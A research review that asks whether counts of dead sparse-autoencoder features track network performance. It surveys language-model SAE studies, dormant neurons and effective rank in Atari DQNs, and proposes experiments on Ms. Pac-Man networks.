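Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To save computation, they started each SAE from the previous one's weights. They removed dead and extremely rare features before the analysis and did not report how many there were. The count would also be hard to interpret, because a feature that died in one SAE would probably start out dead in the next. In one series, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and the later ones on only 5 or 15 million,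 which left less time for dead features to revive.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) used a design much better suited to comparing counts. They trained a separate TopK SAE on each of six checkpoints of a Japanese and English language model with 1.8 billion parameters, from step 10 to step 988,240. Each SAE had 32,768 features, k = 32, and a bias initialized to the geometric median of the activations, which should prevent most deaths due to a large average. But they studied what the features meant and did not report how many were dead. They released the SAEs' weights, so someone else could count the dead features without training new SAEs.

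Both groups found that the kinds of features changed during training. In Xu and colleagues' models, features for single tokens existed from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Inaba and colleagues found mostly meaningless features at the earliest checkpoints. Features for particular words in one language became common next, followed by features for ideas that the two languages share. A language model could therefore improve greatly while its number of live features stayed the same, if meaningful features replaced meaningless ones.

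*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found more dead features when the checkpoints it compared were further apart in training. It used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one list of features for two or three checkpoints together. Because the list is shared, the number of dead features reflects how well the checkpoints fit together. It does not show whether the later, better checkpoint would have had fewer dead features in its own SAE.

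He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found no dead features in four language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. They decomposed the weights that turn a model's final activations into predictions, rather than the activations, and used one dictionary of features for 32 checkpoints of each model. Since no model had dead features, the count could not be used to distinguish the small models from the large ones.

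### Larger models and random ones

Larger language models usually perform better, and they may also have more for an SAE to represent. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that larger models do have more to represent, so an SAE of a given width might have fewer unused features when trained on a larger model. But the comparison did not count dead features, and their number can also change for reasons unrelated to how much there is to represent.

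*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many in a model with 16 times as many parameters. The SAE settings differed because k grew with the size of the model's layers. In the medical search experiments described earlier, SAEs with a larger k had far fewer dead features on the same underlying model. The two models also differ in family and training as well as size. A feature can be live without being interpretable, so these figures are not counts of live features.

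Comparing trained and random networks gives the largest possible difference in performance, since a network with random weights cannot do its task at all. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with the same settings on both kinds of network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. This is a revised version of the paper on randomly initialised transformers from the previous section, so it is not a separate confirmation of that result. The networks were Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with k = 32.

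Many of the standard measures were similar for trained and random networks. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally well in many settings, and automatically written explanations of the features scored almost as high for random networks as for trained ones. The difference in explanation scores was larger for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of consistent word representations. The explanation scores fell to about the level of chance, so the similarity between trained and random networks is not just a result of the test scoring everything highly.

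Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in the random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The paper does not compare the number of dead features. If that number also turned out to be similar, one could not tell a useless network from a working one by counting live features without knowing more about them.

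### The claim about language models

On one slide, DuPlessie writes that having fewer dead features is desirable in language models and implies that the underlying model is better, whereas in Ms. Pac-Man it implies that the model is worse. DuPlessie asks what causes this discrepancy. The slide contains no data or source for the claim about language models, and no study appears to have tested it directly.

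Fewer dead features are desirable in an SAE. Gao and colleagues found that having many dead features makes reconstruction substantially worse and wastes computation. But this finding is about the quality of the SAE, which can improve while the language model stays the same. The slide may have extended a well-supported claim about SAEs to the models they are trained on.

Results from language models suggest that the share of dead features in an SAE is unlikely to be a general guide to the performance of the model it is trained on. In the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, the share varied greatly with the SAE's width. Brzozowski and Chung changed how they trained SAEs on two language models of very different sizes and nearly eliminated dead features in both cases. Neither language model improved, and afterwards their SAEs had similar numbers of dead features. The same change also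 reduced the share of dead features in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features.

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, including GPT-2 and the newer ModernBERT, so the number of dead features cannot show which of these models is best. They also found that most features were dead in an SAE trained on AlphaFold3, which is very good at predicting protein structures, so having many dead features does not imply a poor network. In ESM3, the share of dead features differed greatly between layers, even though performance is a property of the whole network.

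The number of dead features could still be related to performance among language models with the same architecture and similar activations, if the SAEs had identical settings and were wide enough to leave some features dead. Larger models have been found to need wider SAEs, which gives some reason to expect such a relation. But nobody has shown that it exists, so there may be no discrepancy between language models and Ms. Pac-Man to explain.

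## Earlier claims about inactive neurons and effective rank

Well before DuPlessie counted dead features, researchers tried to relate a DQN's performance to its internal activity by measuring the network directly, without an SAE. Their measures included the number of dormant neurons, which are almost inactive, and effective rank, the number of directions that a layer's activity takes up. Both seemed at first to track how well an agent plays, but the link often weakened or disappeared when researchers tested a wider range of networks and training setups. In the two main Atari studies, the last layer before the outputs has 512 neurons, as does the layer whose activity DuPlessie's SAEs take as input.

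### Dormant neurons in game-playing networks

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "dormant neuron" in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They score each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation over a batch of inputs by the average for its layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose four neurons have average absolute activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. No neuron is dormant at τ = 0, but the last one is dormant at τ = 0.1. A neuron's score also depends on the rest of the layer. If the first neuron averaged 400 instead of 4, the other three would all score below 0.1 with no change in their own activity.

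In DQNs, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues attribute much of this rise to changes in the targets, the values the network is trained to output. A DQN's targets depend partly on its own estimates of future rewards, so they change as it learns. To imitate this, they trained an image classifier and shuffled the correct labels every 20 passes through the data. Dormancy rose, with a jump at each shuffle, but fell when the labels stayed fixed. In DQNs that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, dormancy still rose, but it fell when the targets were fixed too. This suggests that changing inputs are not the main cause.

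The number of active neurons in these DQNs does not appear to reflect how many are needed to play the game. When the researchers doubled and quadrupled the width of the layers, the share of dormant neurons stayed about the same, so the number of active ones grew with the network. If the number of active neurons matched a fixed number needed for the game, the dormant share should have risen.

### Why pruning changes nothing and recycling helps

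Sokar and colleagues removed neurons from a DQN as they became dormant during training, and its scores were about the same as without the removals. The researchers then tried to reactivate dormant neurons with a method called ReDo, which runs every 1,000 training updates.

1. Find the neurons with scores at or below τ.
2. Replace their incoming weights with new random ones.
3. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

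They tested ReDo on 17 Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, with five runs per game. ReDo helped most when the DQN made more training updates for each step of play. The extra updates alone increased dormancy and made scores collapse, but they improved scores when ReDo recycled the dormant neurons.

The two results are compatible because pruning tests a neuron's current contribution, while recycling changes the neuron so that it can contribute later. Removing a neuron that outputs zero on every input has no effect on the next layer. Such a neuron also cannot recover through ordinary training, because a ReLU neuron that never activates passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. Recycling gives it new incoming weights, so it responds to some inputs again. Its outgoing weights are set to zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged at first, but training can then adjust them where the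 neuron's response is useful.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers recycled the same number of neurons but chose either random ones or the most active ones, performance collapsed. The benefit therefore came from recycling inactive neurons, not just from adding new random weights.

Another experiment tested how well a DQN with many dormant neurons could learn something new. It and a freshly initialised network were both trained to copy the outputs of a good player. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and accumulated more dormant neurons. This is weaker evidence about dormancy, because long training also changes many other things in a network.

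Recycling did not help agents that controlled simulated robots, which Sokar and colleagues attribute to the networks being larger than the tasks required. With half-width networks on one of these tasks, recycling raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472, but this gain is smaller than the reported uncertainties of ±953 and ±648.

In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Klein, Luther and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant neurons are a main cause of a network's declining ability to learn or only a symptom. The recycling results suggest that dormant neurons are at least part of the cause in some DQNs. Those results do not show that the number of dormant neurons predicts an agent's current score, and the pruning result is a reason to doubt that it does.

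### Effective rank

A layer can have few dormant neurons and still produce activity with very little variety. If one neuron always outputs twice as much as another, both are active, but together they carry no more information than one of them. Effective rank accounts for such overlap.

To compute it, one records the layer's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A standard decomposition then finds perpendicular directions that together account for all the activity and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the activity lies along it. With D neurons and singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_D, the effective rank is the smallest k for which

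(s₁ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + … + s_D) ≥ 1 − δ.

δ is usually 0.01, so the chosen directions must account for 99% of the total. The table gives three examples for a layer of four neurons.

| Singular values | Running share of the total | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 4 |
| 60, 30, 9.5, 0.5 | 60%, 90%, 99.5%, 100% | 3 |
| 99.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 99.5%, 99.8%, 99.9%, 100% | 1 |

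Effective rank cannot exceed the number of neurons that are ever active. If 112 of 512 neurons always output zero, the effective rank is at most 400. Recycling can therefore allow a higher rank. In DQNs that played the game Demon Attack, it raised the average effective rank from 449 to 471.

In 2020 Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported that effective rank often collapsed while agents trained on Atari games, and that in many games the agents' scores fell along with it. Readers could infer that the collapse caused the poor scores, although Kumar and colleagues did not claim this. If it did, researchers could improve an agent by keeping its rank high, or pick the best agent by its rank without having it play.

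### A correlation that vanished in a broader sweep

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at DeepMind in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. Their agents learned offline, meaning from recordings of other agents' games instead of their own play. The researchers then let each agent play and measured its score.

The researchers began with a narrow set of networks that all used one learning algorithm and small training batches and differed mainly in their learning rates. In this set, networks with a higher effective rank tended to score higher. When the researchers added other models and a much wider range of training settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow set, and some with a high rank played badly.

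They trained offline DQNs in 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, to find out which settings mattered. Some networks used ReLU and others used tanh, a function that maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. Rank and score were strongly correlated in the ReLU networks but not in the tanh networks.

The researchers also split the networks at a chosen rank and subtracted the average score of those below it from the average score of those above it. The next table gives the differences in normalised score when the split separates the lowest quarter of ranks from the rest.

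| Game | ReLU networks | tanh networks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 1.654 | 0.028 | 0.954 |
| Asterix | 0.079 | −0.014 | 0.019 |

On Gravitar, the difference among ReLU networks was almost 60 times as large as among tanh networks, where it was not statistically significant. Anyone who saw only the combined figure of 0.954 would expect rank to matter in both kinds of network. The tanh result depends somewhat on the rank used to divide the networks. With the division at the median rank, the difference for tanh networks on Gravitar was 0.185 and significant, but still far below the 1.146 for ReLU networks.

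### Why the "treatment effect" is not causal

Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences average treatment effects, a term from clinical trials. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance. Gulcehre and colleagues measured each network's rank after training and used it to sort the networks into two groups, rather than assigning ranks at random. They warn that the differences are not necessarily causal effects.

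Suppose half of the networks train with a suitable learning rate, and all of them end up with a high rank and an average score of 1. The other half train with a rate that is too high, and all of them end up with a low rank and an average score of 0.2. The "treatment effect" of a high rank is then 0.8. But if the high learning rate lowers the score directly, and not by lowering the rank, raising the rank of the poor networks would not help them. The learning rate is a confounder because it influences both the rank and the score.

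The researchers did change some of the suspected confounders directly. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the average rank by about 67, and lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 reduced it by about 54. They also raised the rank without improving the score. An extra training task that teaches the network to recognise altered versions of the same screen prevented the rank from collapsing when it had a large weight, but it made the agents play worse. Agents trained only to imitate the recorded player had a much higher rank than DQNs and still scored lower.

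These results are evidence against the claim that a higher rank generally improves play, although an extreme collapse in rank can still harm it. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, the network outputs the same estimates for every screen and cannot play sensibly. In the learning-rate experiments, performance was poor only when the rank was severely low, so most of the variation above that level may make little difference.

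### Low rank early and late in training

Effective rank also changes during training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQNs that use ReLU.

| Phase | Effective rank | Dead neurons | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviours | Collapses within a few updates, then slowly rises | Few | Poor |
| Complex behaviours | Rises, then usually levels off | Not reported as a distinct pattern | Good |
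| Underfitting | Collapses again, often to 1 | Many | Often poor |

In Ms. Pac-Man, a DQN with a learning rate of 0.0004 went through all three phases. It soon left the first phase and began to play well, but with further training its rank and score collapsed. In IceHockey, most of the recorded play was close to random. The DQN never got beyond the first phase, so its rank and score stayed low throughout.

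A low rank can therefore mean that a network has barely started to learn or that it has lost what it learned. After a million training updates, the average rank was low at both the lowest and the highest of 12 learning rates. Networks trained at the lowest rate were still in the first phase, while those trained at the highest had reached the last. The number of dead neurons distinguishes the two cases, because it is low in the first phase and high in the last.

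This ambiguity makes it hard to use either measure to choose an agent. In one test, the researchers chose the learning rate that gave either the highest effective rank or the fewest dead neurons, then measured how far the chosen agent fell short of the best. After two million updates, the average shortfall was 0.24 when they chose by rank and 0.45 when they chose by dead neurons, where zero is best. After 20 million updates with the same games and type of agent, the order had reversed, with 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead neurons. The uncertainties were between 0.07 and 0.12.

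DuPlessie's networks learned from their own games instead of recordings, so it is unclear whether any of them reached a late collapse. The Demon Attack DQNs also learned from their own games, and their rank of about 449 out of 512 was far from collapse. But a network that plays poorly and has few live SAE features could still have either learned little or deteriorated, and its final score would not show which.

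### Where the dormancy score fails

Researchers have since questioned whether low activation reliably shows that a neuron has stopped being useful. Klein and colleagues give the example of a tanh neuron stuck near its maximum of 1. Its output is almost the same on every input, so it carries hardly any information and can barely learn, but its activity score is high, so it does not count as dormant.

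ReLU neurons can have a similar problem. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) examine it by measuring the firing rate, the share of inputs on which a neuron is active. A neuron with a rate near zero is dead, while one with a rate near 100% passes its input straight through and no longer separates one kind of input from another. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. Recycling dormant neurons removed most of those that were almost never active, but many of the rest were then active on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tried. On a task that kept adding new classes of image, most neurons became inactive despite recycling, and accuracy was worse than with no remedy.

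Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measure gradients, not activations!* that the dormancy score is unreliable in many newer networks. They identify three design features that cause trouble:

- Some networks split into branches and add the results together, so the activations after the merger do not show what each branch contributed.
- Functions such as leaky ReLU let a neuron pass on a small signal even when its input is negative, so an output near zero need not mean that the neuron is dead.
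- Normalisation layers rescale the activity of a whole layer, which hides differences between its neurons.

An alternative score replaces a neuron's activation with its gradient, which indicates how strongly training is still changing it. In a comparison of the two scores on BRO-net, a branched network with normalisation that controlled a simulated dog, recycling neurons by activation reset many that were still learning and missed others that had stopped. Removing neurons with low gradient scores did less harm than removing those with low activations.

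In plain ReLU networks the two scores largely agree. Liu and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron with zero activation on every input also has zero gradient, and recycling neurons by either score worked about equally well in a simple image classifier. DuPlessie's DQNs are small, plain ReLU networks, so the criticism may matter less for them, though it matters more when τ is above 0. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drone networks, points out that a dormant neuron can still receive a substantial gradient, and reserves "silent" for neurons whose activation and gradient are both close to zero.

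Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a different group, propose in *Stagnant Neuron* to compare a neuron's gradient with the size of its incoming weights, because a given gradient makes less difference to a neuron with large weights. They call a neuron stagnant if this ratio is less than a quarter of the layer's average. In networks that controlled teams of agents, the numbers of stagnant, dormant and low-gradient neurons changed differently over the same training run. When the researchers altered the gradients to make more neurons stagnant, the network's errors in a simple two-player game increased. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one small task.

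### Dormancy in larger networks

In some newer networks, higher dormancy still accompanies worse performance. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trained agents on 16 games with screen images of varying resolution. In the easy version of the games, a widely used design called Impala had more dormant neurons as the resolution increased, and its scores eventually fell. In the hard version, its dormancy fell slightly and its scores rose. A modified design, Impoola, had fewer dormant neurons in both versions and scored higher overall. It differs mainly in averaging the image features over the whole screen before passing them on, which keeps the network from growing with the resolution.

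The same pattern would appear if some other problem caused both the dormancy and the poor scores. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe a likely example in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As they added layers to Atari agents, dormancy rose while effective rank, gradients and scores fell. When they then added connections that carry the image features directly to every later layer, the gradients no longer faded and the deep networks played well. Weak gradients are therefore a plausible common cause of the dormancy, low rank and poor scores, so dormancy and low rank may not have made the deep networks fail.

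A network's size alone does not determine how many of its neurons become dormant. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports rising dormancy and collapsing gradients in large, fully connected networks. Both problems were much milder in equally large networks with many of the connections removed.

### What carries over to dead features

DuPlessie's 24 networks all have the same design, much like the narrow set in the effective-rank study. In that study, rank and score were correlated in ReLU networks under the narrow set's settings, but the correlation disappeared when the activation function or learning rate changed. The narrow result still holds for those networks, but it supports only limited conclusions about other networks and about causes. It is unknown whether the relation between live features and score would also disappear under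 such changes.

The evidence from recycling dormant neurons does not apply to dead features. Recycling can change how the agent learns and plays because it replaces neurons in the agent itself, whereas reviving a dead feature changes only the autoencoder and leaves the DQN's play unchanged. The number of dead features can at most be a symptom of something in the DQN that affects its play.

Neurons and features also have different healthy levels of activity. Robine and colleagues argue that a neuron distinguishes inputs best when it is active on about half of them. DuPlessie puts the upper limit for an interpretable SAE feature at about 10% of inputs, so a feature that is inactive on most screens may be working as intended. Dormant neurons are also easier to count than dead features. Sokar and colleagues found about the same share of dormant neurons with batches of 32 inputs as with 1,024,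 but samples this small would not be nearly enough to tell a rare feature from a dead one.

Dormant neurons and low rank could still affect the number of live features indirectly. A neuron that always outputs zero gives the SAE nothing to reconstruct, and Simon and colleagues found that many features die when a layer's activity varies in very few directions. A collapsed layer in a DQN might therefore cause both few live features and a low score, so the number of dormant neurons and the effective rank are useful controls. Collapse could explain weak players with few live features, but not weak players with many.

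Two DQNs could also have almost the same effective rank but very different numbers of live features, at least early in SAE training. Suppose all 512 neurons vary equally and independently. The effective rank is 507 if their average activation is zero, and 506 if the average is large enough to give an outlier severity of 4. At that severity, by the formula from Simon and colleagues, about 82% of the features in an untrained SAE with DuPlessie's settings would be dead.

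## Experiments that would separate the explanations

At least five explanations could account for the link between the number of live features and score in the 24 Ms. Pac-Man networks, and more than one may be true. Each predicts a different result when the other factors are equal.

| Explanation | Prediction if the other factors are equal |
|---|---|
| The task needs a certain number of features | The hump remains. Its peak stays put when the SAE gets wider and differs between games. |
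| Good and bad players see different game states | The hump disappears when all the SAEs use the same screens. |
| Activation geometry differs between networks | Networks with the same γ and equally many directions in use show no link. |
| Inactive neurons shrink the layer | Networks with equally many active neurons show no link. |
| SAE training varies by chance | New SAEs for the same networks give different counts, and the hump does not return. |

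An SAE's random starting weights are unrelated to the game score, so chance can create a coincidental link between dead features and the score or obscure a real one, but it cannot produce a lasting link.

Inactive neurons could explain only the left side of the hump. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026), three networks trained on Pong with the same recipe and a frozen, random image-processing stage ended up with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons in a layer of 64. The network with 5 levelled off at a score of 14, while the other two reached 18.4 and 18.7. Three networks are too few to prove much, but their scores look more like a plateau than a peak.

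### The screens each network sees

DuPlessie trained each SAE on games played by its own network and counted live features on games by that same network. A player that dies early sees few situations, so its SAE may need few features. A mediocre player that wanders the maze may see more situations than a good one that takes an efficient route. The worst players would then have the fewest live features, mediocre ones the most, and the best a moderate number, even if all the networks represented the same concepts.

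The amount of SAE training may also have varied. Every network played 20,000 games for its SAE, so networks that survived longer supplied more screens, and longer training gives dead features more time to revive. A new study should train every SAE on the same number of screens.

The experiment should also use a shared set of screens, with equal numbers from every network's games. Researchers would train one group of SAEs on each network's own screens and another on the shared set, then count the live features of both groups on both kinds of screen. If the hump appears only when the SAEs use the networks' own screens, differences in the states the networks visit are the likely cause.

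The shared set includes screens that some networks never reach in their own play, and those networks' activations on them may be unusual. DuPlessie found that avoidable errors were slightly more common in unfamiliar states, although the networks often played well after ten seconds without control of the game. If the two sets of screens give different results, researchers should check whether the difference comes mainly from the unfamiliar screens.

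Comparing networks on shared screens also doesn't control for their training, during which better players saw different states. Gulcehre and colleagues used tandem training, which does control for this. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights learn from the same screens in the same order, and only one of them chooses the moves. The passive network usually ends up playing much worse. If the SAEs of such pairs had similar numbers of live features on shared screens despite the gap in scores, the number would seem to depend more on the training data than on skill. A difference would be harder to interpret, since passive networks may play badly for reasons that don't affect ordinary ones.

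### A study with enough networks

The main study could take the following form.

1. Choose four games and train 120 networks on each, with the same design and settings but different random seeds. A seed determines the starting weights and other random choices.
2. Train five SAEs on each network's own screens and five on the shared set, changing only the SAE's seed.
3. Count live features on a million screens drawn from many different games.
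4. Measure each network's average score in separate games.
5. Test each game for an inverted U with separate lines on the two sides of the peak.

This comes to 480 networks and 4,800 SAEs. The SAEs are small, with about 2.1 million weights each at DuPlessie's settings.

The figure of 120 networks comes from a power calculation that assumes the count and the score have a correlation of 0.4 on the left of the peak and −0.4 on the right. With about 62 networks on each side, each line has a 90% chance of being significant at the 5% level, and both are significant about 81% of the time. With 12 on each side, as in an even split of DuPlessie's networks, each line would be significant only about a quarter of the time.

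Published guidance for reinforcement learning suggests fewer training runs, but for estimating average performance. Testing for a hump is harder because it requires estimating a slope on each side. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a DQN on a simple navigation task for which several common types of confidence interval missed the true average after 10 runs. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave an accurate average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that 10 runs per game can be enough when researchers pool several games and resample the runs separately within each one, but that three runs gave intervals that were too narrow.

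The proposed study could use the same resampling method, resampling whole networks. The paper's preferred summary, the average of the middle half of the scores, would not suit the study because it leaves out the networks that play worst, which are part of the evidence for a hump.

The researchers should publish the definition of a dead feature, the SAE settings, the rules for excluding networks and the test for a hump before they look at any results. Li, for example, chose the SAEs, the inputs and the success criteria for a study of language-model SAEs before evaluating any method, and marked the analyses added later. Networks that never learned to play need a separate rule, because a few of them could create the left side of the hump. The researchers could include these networks in the main analysis, then repeat it without them.

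### How much the count varies between SAEs

Training several SAEs on each network lets researchers distinguish real differences between networks from chance variation in SAE training. The table gives invented counts of live features for four networks, with three SAEs trained on each.

| Network | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 340 | 400 | 390 |
| B | 420 | 510 | 420 | 450 |
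| C | 410 | 440 | 500 | 450 |
| D | 540 | 450 | 540 | 510 |

Network D has the most live features and C the fewest when measured with the first SAE alone, but B has the most and A the fewest when measured with the second.

1. Compute the variance of the three counts within each network and average the results, which gives 2,400. This is the noise from SAE training, with a standard deviation of 49 features.
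2. Compute the variance of the four averages, which also happens to be 2,400.
3. Divide the noise by the number of SAEs per network: 2,400 / 3 = 800. Noise alone would make the averages vary this much.
4. Subtract: 2,400 − 800 = 1,600. This is the estimated variance due to real differences between networks.

A count from a single SAE has a total variance of 1,600 + 2,400 = 4,000, only 40% of which comes from the network. Averaging the counts from five SAEs per network would raise this share to 77%.

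Noise in the counts lowers the R² of a hump-shaped relation more than that of a straight-line one. If the counts and the noise are both normally distributed, the R² of a straight-line relation is multiplied by the share of the variance in the counts that is real, and the R² of a symmetrical hump is multiplied by the square of that share. The next table shows the effect for a true R² of 0.50 and the noise in the example.

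| SAEs per network | Real share of variance | R² of a line | R² of a hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.43 | 0.38 |

This puts a rough limit on the noise in the Ms. Pac-Man study. For a symmetrical hump to have an R² of 0.268, DuPlessie's adjusted figure, at least 52% of the variance in the counts must be real, because 0.52² is about 0.27. The limit is uncertain because the R² has a wide margin of error. The actual noise could be much smaller than in the example, since the dead-feature counts in the medical search experiments varied little between training runs.

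The number of dead features could vary between runs even if the reconstruction errors are similar. Li trained eight pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of a small language model, and the share of variance left unexplained at the first layer ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094. Two of the eight runs had the same starting weights but used the data in a different order. Adding two runs like these for some of the DQNs would show whether the order of the screens also affects the count.

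Testing an SAE on more sets of texts cannot replace training more SAEs with different seeds. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared how closely features match between SAEs on texts about animals and texts about family. With five SAEs, the uncertainty from the training seed was about twice as large as that from the choice of texts.

Chanin (2026) applied a similar analysis to SAE quality scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed enough between the variants to confidently rule out chance, and on several of the others a different variant scored best with each seed. Chanin also calculated how far apart two single measurements must be for the difference to be reliable. By the same method, two single-SAE counts in the example would have to differ by about 160 features,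 which is more than half the range of DuPlessie's live counts.

### Predicting the scores of new networks

If a hump turns up again, researchers could test whether the live count predicts anything that simpler measurements do not. They could fit a model to nine-tenths of the networks in a game, predict the scores of the rest, and repeat this until they have predicted every network's score once. One model would use only γ, effective rank and the number of dormant neurons, all of which come from a single pass over the activations. A second model would add the live count and its square. The live count is useful only if the second model makes clearly smaller errors.

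Studying only networks that share a recipe cannot establish whether the relation holds for other recipes, and in the broad sweep of offline agents described earlier, the link between effective rank and score disappeared. A second group of networks should therefore vary in learning rate, activation function and layer size. Methods for analysing such a group are available from research on image classifiers, where the same problem arises in predicting how well a network will handle new images.

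In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, and tested over 40 possible predictors. To show how a setting can act as a confounder, they imagine a predictor that identifies a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the outcome is 0.362 across all the networks, but falls to 0.11 when they compare only networks that differ in a single setting and average over the seven settings.

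Researchers should test the live count in the same way. Rank correlation is suited to a steady trend, so if the score peaks at an intermediate live count, they would have to rank the networks by the score that the curve predicts instead of by the count itself. Jiang and colleagues also test whether a predictor still provides information about the outcome once the settings are known. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses this test together with rank correlation and adjusted R².

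The study should report the result for the worst game and the worst group of settings alongside the average, because a good average can hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) judged 24 predictors by their worst results across experimental conditions, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and none did better than chance. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that many correlations reported across image classifiers no longer held among networks with the same architecture. The live count carries the opposite risk, since its correlation was observed within one architecture and may fail when the architecture changes.

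### Changing the SAE

Retraining the SAEs with other methods can change the counts but not the scores. Mean-centring is the most informative change because it removes the effect of the average activation. If the hump disappears, the original counts probably reflected γ more than the number of concepts. If the hump remains, the average activation is not the explanation, but variance concentrated in a few directions still could be, which whitening would test.

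The absence of a hump would mean little if centring left almost no dead features, because every network would then have about 2,048 live features and the counts could not vary with the score. The researchers would have to widen the SAEs until some features stayed dead.

AuxK would be a useful comparison because it does little to revive features that are dead-by-ReLU from the start. If the hump persisted with AuxK but disappeared with centring, that would suggest those features cause it. The SAEs should also be trained at several learning rates, because a hump that appears at only one would not be a property of the networks. Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead features varied widely with the learning rate in ordinary SAEs but stayed low at every rate in mean-centred ones.

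Changing the SAE's width and k tests whether 400–550 is the "true" number of features. If the task determines the peak, it should stay at about the same live count at widths of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. If the peak shifts with the width, the number is meaningful only for one SAE design, although the live count could still rank networks whose SAEs share that design.

Varying k is harder to interpret because it also changes what the features represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that features mix several concepts when k is too small. A larger k also makes features less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never reappeared in other training runs rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between SAEs when they increased either k or the width. A peak that moves with k is therefore evidence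 against a fixed number of features, but it doesn't prove that the networks lack one.

With five SAEs per network, researchers could also count only the features that recur in all five, which may predict performance better than the live count does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of recurring features was far lower in SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights than in SAEs trained on GPT-2 itself. Nobody has tested whether this measure separates good networks from mediocre ones, which is a much finer distinction than trained versus random.

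### Changing the network

Recycling dormant neurons during training would test the explanation that inactive neurons shrink the layer. Researchers would train a new group of networks, half of them randomly assigned to recycling. If the explanation is right, the recycled half should have fewer networks with a low live count, and fewer of those networks should play poorly. The right side of the hump should hardly change. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the halves would be an effect of recycling, but it would not show that the extra live features improved play, since recycling could raise the score and the live count separately.

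Training networks with layers of 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons would also test whether the number of live features depends on the size of the layer. If the count in the best-playing networks roughly doubles each time the layer does, the game does not determine it. If the count stays the same and the scores remain similar, that would support the idea that the game determines it.

Removing features from a working network tests that idea more directly. This is easy with DuPlessie's SAEs because the layer they read feeds straight into the nine outputs, so a feature's effect on each output is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. Suppose a network's output is 50 for moving up and 47 for moving right. A feature with an activation of 2 adds 3 per unit to "up" and 1 per unit to "right". Removing it lowers the outputs to 44 and 45, so the network now moves right instead of up. Removing a feature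 that raises all nine outputs equally never changes the move.

The experiment would go as follows.

1. For each feature, measure how often removing it changes the chosen move in a sample of games.
2. Remove the few features with the least influence.
3. Let the network play new games and record its score.
4. Measure the influence of the remaining features again and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the score falls below 95% of its original value, and note how many features are left.

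Repeating the measurement after each batch is removed handles many cases where two features back each other up, because removing one makes the other influential, so it is kept. The batches must be small, or both features may be removed at once.

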